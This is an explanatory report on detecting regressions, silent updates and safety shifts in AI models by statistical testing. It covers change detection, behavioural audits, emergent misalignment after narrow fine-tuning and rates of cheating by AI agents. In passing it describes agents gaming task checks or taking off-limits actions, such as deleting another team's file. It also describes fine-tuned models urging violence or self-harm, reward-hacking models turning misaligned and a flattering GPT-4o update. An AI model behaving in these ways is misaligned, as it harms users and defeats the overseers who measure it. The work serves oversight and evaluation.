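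A confirmatory test would miss fewer real declines than a stricter threshold. MarginLab could keep the ordinary threshold and run another 350 tasks immediately after each flagged decline. It should judge the flag by the new runs alone, because it selected the original day for its low score, and including that day would bias the result towards a decline. About nine false declines a year would reach the second test, which would confirm one in 40 of them, or one every four or five years. It would confirm a real fall of 10 points about 96% of the time. If that fall lasted a week, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one daily test flagged it. A fault that lasted only a day might end before the second test began, and MarginLab would then wrongly dismiss the flag. Statisticians have also developed tests that allow continuous checking.

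### How many runs a small decline requires

The margin of error shows which falls would look significant. It does not show how likely a tracker is to notice a real one. Statisticians call that probability the power of a test, and they often aim for 80%. To compare two versions with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, the number of runs for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

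where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. For a fall from 58% to 55%, the formula gives about 4,300 runs of each version. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Fall from 58% | Runs of each version | Time at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 94 | 2 days |
| 10 points | 390 | 8 days |
| 5 points | 1,550 | 1 month |
| 3 points | 4,300 | 3 months |
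| 1 point | 38,000 | 2 years |

If the old version's success rate were known exactly, 2,100 runs of the new version would be enough to detect the 3-point fall. A long, stable baseline therefore helps, but the tracker needs a new one whenever it moves to a new model.

These numbers suggest which of the Claude Code faults of 2026 a tracker of this kind could have found. Anthropic's limit on the length of answers lasted four days and lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. If it had also lowered the tracker's score by 3 points, four days of tests would have had about a one-in-seven chance of showing a significant decline. The lower default for reasoning effort lasted 34 days, long enough for 1,700 runs. With an accurate baseline, those runs would have had about a 70% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. Uninterrupted runs would not have detected the third fault, the repeated deletion of Claude's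 earlier reasoning, however many there were.

### Comparing results task by task

The formula above assumes that each version gets its own random selection of tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can detect a smaller decline. This is called a paired comparison, and Miller describes it as a "free" gain in precision.

Suppose an old version solves 400 of 500 tasks and a new one solves 385, a fall from 80% to 77%. If an analyst compares only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, and the fall could easily be chance. Now suppose the two versions had the same result on 465 tasks, only the old version solved 25, and only the new version solved 10. Only the 35 tasks with different results help show which version is better, and a split of 25 to 10 would be unusual if the versions were equally good. The standard error of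 the paired difference is only 1.2 points, so the same 3-point fall is statistically significant.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two versions' scores on the same tasks are correlated. If their standard errors are equal and the correlation is $r$, pairing multiplies the necessary number of tasks by $1 - r$. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the fall from 58% to 55% would take about 2,150 different tasks instead of 4,300. The correlation is probably higher between successive versions of one model than between models from different companies, so pairing should help an outsider who checks for regressions more than one who compares rival models. But the public part of SWE-Bench Pro has only 731 tasks, so the outsider would still have to run tasks more than once.

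### Running the same 50 tasks again and again

MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks. The value of those repetitions depends on whether it is testing Claude Code for a decline on these tasks or in programming generally.

The simple margin is often too wide for measuring performance on these 50 tasks alone. Suppose Claude Code always solves 25 of them, never solves 17, and solves each of the remaining 8 half the time. Its average score is 58%, but only those 8 tasks make the score vary. The one-day margin is then about 5.5 points instead of 13.7, and a score of 50% would be strong evidence of a decline. If the variation stayed the same, MarginLab would need only about 700 runs of each version to detect a fall of 3 points.

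MarginLab can measure how consistent Claude Code is by running it repeatedly in a stable period. If the daily scores vary less than coin tosses would, the margin from the simple formula is too wide and hides real declines. The scores could also vary more, for example if the servers give worse answers on some days than on others. In either case, the observed variation gives a better margin than the formula.

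The 50 tasks are a small sample of programming in general, and repeating them does not make the sample larger. Suppose an update makes Claude Code fail two tasks that it used to solve every time and leaves the other 48 unchanged. Enough repetitions would establish that its score on the 50 tasks fell by 4 points. But even if the 50 were chosen at random from all programming tasks, that result would be consistent with the update breaking anywhere from under 1% to about 14% of them. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 655 runs of January 2026 as 655 separate programming problems.

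Miller separates these two sources of error. If someone runs each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, then

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between tasks} + \frac{\text{average variance between runs}}{K}\right)$$

Running each task more times reduces only the second term of the variance. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repetitions, money is better spent on new tasks.

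Tasks can also resemble each other. The public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 software projects, and a model that misunderstands one project may fail several of its tasks. Miller measured this effect with Anthropic models on a reading test in which many questions concerned the same passage. The true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as unrelated, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for MarginLab's tasks, but 50 tasks from at most 11 projects probably provide less information than 50 unrelated ones.

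Miller advises against removing the variation between runs by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model could look like a complete reversal, because a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 51% of the time always gets it right, while one that would otherwise do so 49% of the time always gets it wrong. The test would also no longer measure the model at the temperature its users have.

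### What better tracking would cost

MarginLab's developer estimated that running 50 tasks a day at Anthropic's API prices would cost $2 to $3 a task, or $100 to $150 a day. The company avoided most of that cost by using a $200-a-month subscription. The developer agreed that the daily margins were too wide to be very useful and said weekly averages were more sensitive.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that inspired SWE-Bench Pro, suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At the same price per task, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. The 4,300 runs needed to detect a 3-point fall would cost about $9,000 to $13,000 for each version. A large business that depends on Claude Code could afford this after an important update, but few volunteers could afford it every week.

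MarginLab could improve its test at no extra cost by spreading its 50 tasks over the day, in case quality varies with the hour, and over several accounts, in case Anthropic is trying out a change on only some customers. Using several accounts would also make it harder for Anthropic to recognise the tests and treat them differently, although there is no evidence that it does so.

MarginLab could also split the daily runs between the latest release of Claude Code and an older one, using the same model and tasks. Each release would get fewer runs, but both would be tested with the same servers on the same day. If only the new release did worse, the fault would probably be in Claude Code, whereas the model or the servers would be more likely causes if both did worse. Such a comparison could have shown that going back to an older release would help with a fault like the one of 26 January.

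## Undisclosed changes and how outsiders detect them

Outsiders would need far fewer tests if they knew when a model had changed. They could compare the versions before and after that date instead of testing every day and wondering whether a low score was due to chance. In practice, they have to rely on what providers publish or detect changes from the model's answers.

### What providers disclose

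*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosts, which run other developers' models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users receive and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Adjusting a safety filter without announcing it would count, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

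The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety reports. Yes-or-no questions are worth up to one point and numerical ones up to three, for a maximum of 37. One author did all the scoring, using only documentation, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and the other checked the evidence. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). The seven hosts were scored on four separate questions, and six of them got three points.

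The total gives equal weight to very unequal things. A change log that a program can read earns one point, and so would a way to verify which model the servers are running. The individual answers are more informative:

| What an outsider can find | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 |
| A public change log | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to call a fixed snapshot | 5 |
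| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently stand for | 2 |
| Change-log entries that flag safety-related changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the model served is the one in the safety report | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not identify which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, although some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers must still trust Anthropic that its servers run that snapshot with the prompt and filters used in testing.

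A low score shows a lack of public information and does not prove misconduct. But better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes when they change. Customers can still call old versions by their hashes. Like a snapshot, though, a hash of the model does not protect against faults in the serving software.

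The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service filters the content of OpenAI's models by default in a way OpenAI's own API does not. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the precision it uses for each model. A safety report on the original model may therefore describe a somewhat different product from the one a customer bought.

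Contracts can discourage outsiders from checking models. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and five other companies have clauses against building competing products that might also cover it. Abraham and Bucknall gave all six companies zero points on this question. That may be too harsh on the five, since outsiders such as MarginLab openly publish tests of their models. Still, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns.

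### Ten models under one name

A business that called "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 to December 2025 used ten successive versions without having to change its code. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists them, from V2-0517 to V3.2. In April 2026 the company pointed the name at an eleventh, a mode of V4-Flash, and announced that the name would stop working on 24 July. It has handled newer names the same way, introducing "deepseek-flash" on 10 September 2026 and putting a new version behind it on 17 October.

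DeepSeek announced each of these updates in a dated log entry, so customers can tell when to test. But the entries mostly list higher benchmark scores, with little about what might have got worse, so customers usually can't tell from them what to look for. A September 2025 entry does mention a fix for a problem users had reported, in which answers mixed Chinese and English or contained abnormal characters.

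Choosing a snapshot over an alias gives the customer time to test a new version before adopting it. But the customer keeps the old version's faults until they switch, and they have to switch when the provider retires the snapshot.

### Which updates should require a report or a new test

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, studied 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm) because they added features, improved capabilities or made a model more widely available. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

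The 61.1% includes updates that might create a new risk even if they work perfectly, such as one that brings a model to a new platform, so it is not a base rate for regressions. The study also depends on changelogs, so it could not count changes that developers never announced.

The Future Society proposes full risk assessments for updates that expand a model's capabilities, features or reach, and simpler assessments or none for minor improvements. This would save effort, but someone has to decide in advance which updates are minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be minor, but the updated model flattered users.

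Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, two of which depend on how the model behaves after the change:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move beyond a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the model's documentation |
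| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or a similar part | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds open, and the choice would matter a great deal. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's benchmarks and safety tests, so it might have set off only the drift trigger, in which case OpenAI would have had to update a document rather than repeat its safety tests. A provider could also train a model to do well on a known set of prompts while its answers to other prompts drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones.

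The component trigger needs no measurement, and it might have helped with the Claude faults of August 2025. If Anthropic had publicly logged its traffic change of 29 August, users could have noticed that complaints rose on the same day. But a log of every routine adjustment would be long, and most entries would be unrelated to any complaint.

### Log-probability tracking

A customer can also detect changes without the provider's help. Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to check whether a model has changed. Further training usually changes all of a model's weights slightly, so even the log-probabilities for a meaningless prompt shift a little.

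The method has four steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this, for example ten times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log-probability in each set of responses, and calculate how far apart the averages are:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{earlier average}_i - \text{later average}_i\,\right|$$

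where $n$ is the number of different tokens. If a token is missing from a response, the lowest log-probability in that response takes its place.

4. Find out how often chance would produce so large a value of $S$.

The last step is necessary because the numbers vary even when the model has not changed. Servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They pool all 20 responses, divide them at random into two groups of ten, recalculate $S$, and repeat this many times. If the model has not changed, the value of $S$ from the real division by date should be typical of the values from the random divisions.

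Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the earlier set and −0.58, −1.09 and −3.20 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.20, and their mean, $S$, is 0.13. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions of the combined data give a value at least that high, chance is an unlikely explanation.

To evaluate the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score on the test than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

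| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking may be more accurate than the algebra questions, but the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap considerably. The questions cost about 2,400 times as much. Log-probability tracking was also much better at finding very small changes, and could often detect a single step of further training on one example. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that alters the weights far less.

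### Tracking 189 services every hour

Chauvin and colleagues then used log-probability tracking for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider. Testing that many endpoints hourly at the usual 5% level would produce about 227 false alarms a day, so they adopted a much stricter rule. Each hour they calculated $S$ from two consecutive sets of 24 responses. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

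The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in the equivalent of 6.9 years of tracking OpenAI's endpoints. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

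The strict rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also makes the method much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory. For $S$ to reach 1.0, the tokens' probabilities must typically change by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.13 in the example above would not count, however clearly the permutation test showed it. The AUC of 0.915 therefore does not apply to the hourly tracking, and nobody knows how many smaller changes the tracking missed.

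The method would also be likely to miss a fault that affects few requests. If the fault affected 0.8% of them, as the misrouting of Sonnet 4 did at first, a set of 24 test requests would have only about a 17% chance of producing at least one bad response. Even if one appeared, the other 23 responses would dilute its effect on the average.

Many services cannot be tracked in this way because they do not return log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% returned them. Tracking also becomes more expensive if a provider sets a minimum output length. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from a stored copy.

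### Detecting a change from the words alone

Members of the same team later found a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic can change which one it chooses. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

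One detection method sends random single tokens to the model three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer as test prompts. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. Each later check for a change needs only three answers to each of five prompts. In the laboratory, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that used only the model's output text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

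The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. On 29 January the company had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, but replacing a whole model is a very large change, so this case does not show that the method finds subtle updates in real services.

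Ordinary prose can also reveal a change. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary in text from different models. They had each of five older OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, so their approach needs far more text than a one-token test. They mainly distinguished between separate models rather than slightly different versions of one.

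### Testing whether a chosen behaviour has shifted

None of these methods shows whether a model has become worse. To find out, the customer has to choose a behaviour and measure it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a program to score each answer from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is. The auditor sets a tolerance, the largest shift to ignore. The test gives the same prompts to an approved version and the current one, compares the scores as they arrive, and stops as soon as the evidence of a larger shift is strong enough.

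An ordinary significance test is not valid when it is repeated as new data arrive, because each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran one at the 5% level after each new observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Richter and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions' scores will differ. After each prompt, the wealth changes as follows:

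$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \frac{1 + \varphi(\text{approved version's score}) - \varphi(\text{current version's score})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and $\varphi$ is a small neural network that sets the bet. The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it cannot use a result to bet on that same result. If the behaviour has shifted by no more than the tolerance, the average difference between the two $\varphi$ values is at most $\varepsilon$. Each bet then multiplies the auditor's wealth on average by at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so the auditor cannot expect to make money.

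The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Suppose the behaviour is within the tolerance, but the test still raises an alarm with probability $p$. An auditor who always stops at an alarm then has an expected wealth of at least $20p$. Since the bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, $p$ is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds for the whole test, however many times the auditor checks the results.

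If the behaviour has shifted, the network learns to make profitable bets and the wealth grows. With no tolerance and steady growth of 3% per prompt, the wealth would pass 20 and trigger the alarm after 102 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 would slow the growth to about 2% and delay the alarm until prompt 154. With a tolerance above about 0.03, the wealth would never grow.

Richter and colleagues deliberately undid the safety training of three small open models, saving ten versions of each along the way, and ran the test on them with its tolerance set to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

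They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. All five resulting models were more toxic than the original. The test detected all five every time when the researchers set a very low tolerance, equal to the shift caused by changing only the original model's sampling settings. It detected fewer as they raised the tolerance towards the size of the real shift.

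Another experiment compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya-23, a model built for many languages, and the test nearly always found a difference within 100 prompts. Aya-23 was the much better translator. An alarm therefore shows only that a behaviour has shifted, and the auditor still has to check whether it improved or worsened.

The guarantee covers only one behaviour, so an auditor tracking ten would have to wait for a wealth of 200 on each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. A long-running test can also become slow to react. With a tolerance of 0.0038, 1,000 uneventful prompts would shrink the wealth to about 0.02, and a later shift would have to multiply it by nearly 900 to set off the alarm. Restarting the test after each update solves this, but each restart carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. The test may also miss a change that appears only in rare situations,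 and it needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which does not yet exist for deception.

The scoring program can change too. Many companies use another language model to grade answers, and that model's provider may update it without notice. A falling score could mean that the product is worse or that the grader has become stricter. Li had the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. Changes in the product cannot affect those old answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. This method detected that a newer model had replaced the grader in all 60 trials.

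### What to do when a model has changed

Detecting every change risks overdiagnosis, which is why thyroid scans did so much harm in South Korea. One step of further training changes a model, but rarely in a way that matters to a customer. If the customer treated each alarm as a regression, they would spend most of their effort on harmless updates, and a more sensitive detector would make this worse.

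Even honest providers make undocumented changes that affect their models' answers, such as a new default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for such changes when looking for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Ordinary changes mainly shift all the answers together, whereas secret substitution adds some answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The method looks for those unlikely answers, so it can detect substitution that affects only a small share of requests. It might also help detect accidental misrouting, which leaves a similar pattern.

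A change detector is still useful if the customer treats an alarm only as a reason to test. It costs a few dollars a year and can show outsiders roughly when a test is worth running. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking this way, as a first stage that leads to a fuller investigation.

Running the programming tasks only after an alarm could save a lot of money. At the prices MarginLab gave, running enough of them every week to detect a 3-point decline would cost around half a million dollars a year or more. At 0.86 suspected changes a year, a customer who waited for an alarm would run them about once a year. After the alarm and before the programming tasks, the customer could use the test of a chosen behaviour, which needs only a few hundred prompts when the shift is fairly large.

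This arrangement would miss any fault that the first stage cannot detect. For example, a one-token test sent to the API would not have revealed the repeated deletion of Claude's reasoning in Claude Code. Customers therefore still need to run some tests on a fixed schedule, using the whole product as they normally do.

### Release tests for business customers

Researchers have urged customers to run their own regression tests since at least 2024. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, from that year, Ma, Yang and Kästner studied an application that used a language model to detect toxic comments. They found that an update could make results worse and could change which prompt worked best. A customer who tests only the old prompt might therefore reject a better model, so it is worth trying a few others before deciding.

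In Chishti's framework, the company sets its own standard for each type of risk. In one example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every structured output must have the right format, and no code may contain a security violation. If a new version fails any of these standards, a "compatibility gate" blocks it until someone reviews the problem.

The evidence for this framework comes from a small trial in which Chishti and two colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times by hand. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable from model to model, but structured outputs were not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in the wrong language. Either fault could break a customer's software even if the model were more capable overall.

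In the same trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggested that Anthropic had silently changed its systems, but they did too few runs to rule out chance. A model that passes a test 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs. The researchers also used Claude's website, where they could not select an exact snapshot, and mostly compared models that Anthropic sells under different names. The trial therefore does not show how often silent updates cause such incompatibilities.

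Requiring a 100% pass rate can also block good updates. A model that produces the right format 99% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 runs, and the current version might do no better. A company could check each output automatically, repeat any request that fails, and block an update only if it clearly produces more errors than the current version.

For tasks with a limited set of answers, such as sorting insurance claims into categories, there is a cheaper way to compare two versions. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs both on the same requests and looks only at those where their answers differ. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the update has made no difference. For accuracy, this means that

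$$\text{fall in accuracy} \leq \text{share of requests on which the versions disagree}$$

If two versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 claims, the new one can be at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate across the 10,000. A company that can accept a drop of 1 point therefore does not need people to check any answers, though it must still allow for chance in its choice of claims. If the versions disagree more often, people can check a sample of the disagreements. Like the betting test, this method lets the company look at the results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms.

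In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human checking. When people did have to check answers, they checked 327 in a typical comparison, versus 2,906 if they picked requests at random. The method detected 98.6% of real regressions and raised no false alarms. Most of the experiments used simple classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. The guarantee also does not cover open-ended writing, where two versions rarely produce the same words and someone has to judge which answer is better.

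All these release tests work best when the customer can call the old and new snapshots side by side and stay with the old one if the new one fails. A customer that uses an alias may discover a regression only after the provider has replaced the model. The customer can then adjust its prompts or switch to another provider, but it needs to have tested that alternative beforehand.

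## Safety tests after an update: side effects of narrow training, and rare failures

An update can make a model less safe in areas unrelated to the update's purpose. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

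### Models trained on insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which the training examples were programming tasks with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as educational. Neither group became misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. The implied purpose of the code seems to have mattered too. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

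*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which other kinds of training data had the same effect, including incorrect advice and even harmless material, such as unusual tastes in art. An ordinary update could also cause the effect by accident. Models that learned to cheat because of a badly designed reward have become broadly misaligned, including in the kind of training that companies use for their products.

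Most of these studies used a handful of questions and reported a single score. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with dangerous activities. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with the original. They left out items on the subject of the training data, such as requests for malware when the data was insecure code, because failures there would not be side effects. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the harm came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

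Models with nearly the same score on Betley's original questions could have very different faults. A developer that tracks one overall safety score might therefore see no change while deception rises and discrimination falls. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so chance may explain some of the differences.

### How far the side effects reach

Side effects seem strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance by comparing the long lists of numbers that the original model uses to represent prompts. They calculated how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where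 −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the stage of processing that gave the best result.

This result bears on a dispute about why narrow training has side effects. Some researchers think it gives the model an evil persona, in which case a few questions on any subject might reveal the problem. Li and colleagues disagree, because when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, its evilness did not depend on how far the questions were from the training data. If they are right, a developer needs to test many areas, because a clean result in one is weak evidence about the others.

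Small features of the training data can matter. In the same study, bad advice caused much less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as code with the same content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after training on a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. A developer that has fixed a regression with a little extra training should therefore keep testing for it after later updates.

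The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that identical fine-tuning can give two models different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. A dataset that did no harm to an earlier model may therefore harm a newer one.

### What to test after a narrow update

The insecure-code experiments show why a developer that has trained a model to write better code should run a broad set of safety tests as well as coding tests, even if the update had nothing to do with safety. The developer can ask more questions in areas close to the new training data, where side effects are most likely, but should still ask some in every area.

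A broad set of tests can find regressions that tests of only the improved areas would miss. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model was better than Sonnet 4.6 at following Anthropic's principles and resisting misuse. But it was slightly easier to lead astray by giving it a harmful system prompt or writing the beginning of its answer for it.

Broad testing also produces more false alarms, just as extra measures would for MarginLab's tracker. If eight independent behaviours are each tested at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 34% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Retesting the flagged behaviour with new questions would remove most false alarms. If the regression is real, the developer can look for its cause as Domingues and colleagues did, by training a second version on the same prompts with better answers.

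### How often AI agents cheat

Some failures are serious but rare. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public tracker that includes a test of cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent cheats if it satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose, or does something off-limits to finish the task. In one example, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

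Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant of a scenario five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
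| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

About ten runs of each model would usually be enough to tell the best model from the worst. The order of the top models is much less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. A test of that size could probably detect a difference like the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, since that takes about 126 runs of each model. Telling a rate of 0.8% from one of 1.1% would take about 16,400 runs of each.

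### How many runs a rare failure requires

Suppose an update doubles an agent's cheating rate from 0.8% to 1.6%. The formula for comparing two success rates works for failures too. To detect the change at the 5% level with 80% power, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [0.008 \times 0.992 + 0.016 \times 0.984]}{(0.016 - 0.008)^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

runs of each version. In 125 runs the old version would cheat once on average, and the new one twice. The new version would also have a 13% chance of not cheating at all ($0.984^{125}$), which could easily pass for an improvement.

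A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the model might therefore still fail up to 1% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly as failures get rarer:

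| Failure rate | Clean runs needed to show that the rate is lower | Runs of each version needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 430 |
| 0.8% | 375 | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Even the lowest of these rates can matter. If customers give an agent ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 failures a day.

Testing in situations that make the failure more likely can save many runs. If more tempting tasks raised the cheating rate tenfold for both versions, the developer would be comparing 8% with 16%, which takes about 255 runs of each version instead of 2,900. But these rates no longer estimate how often customers will meet the failure. The method also assumes that a version that cheats more on tempting tasks cheats more in ordinary work.

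The formulas also assume independent runs. As with MarginLab's 50 programming tasks, repeating the same scenarios reveals little about other situations. If an agent cheated in none of 25 randomly sampled scenarios, it might still cheat every time in up to about 11% of all such situations. The developer should also look at each scenario separately, because an agent that has begun to cheat every time in one scenario may have a specific fault that is easy to find.

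### Errors in counting failures

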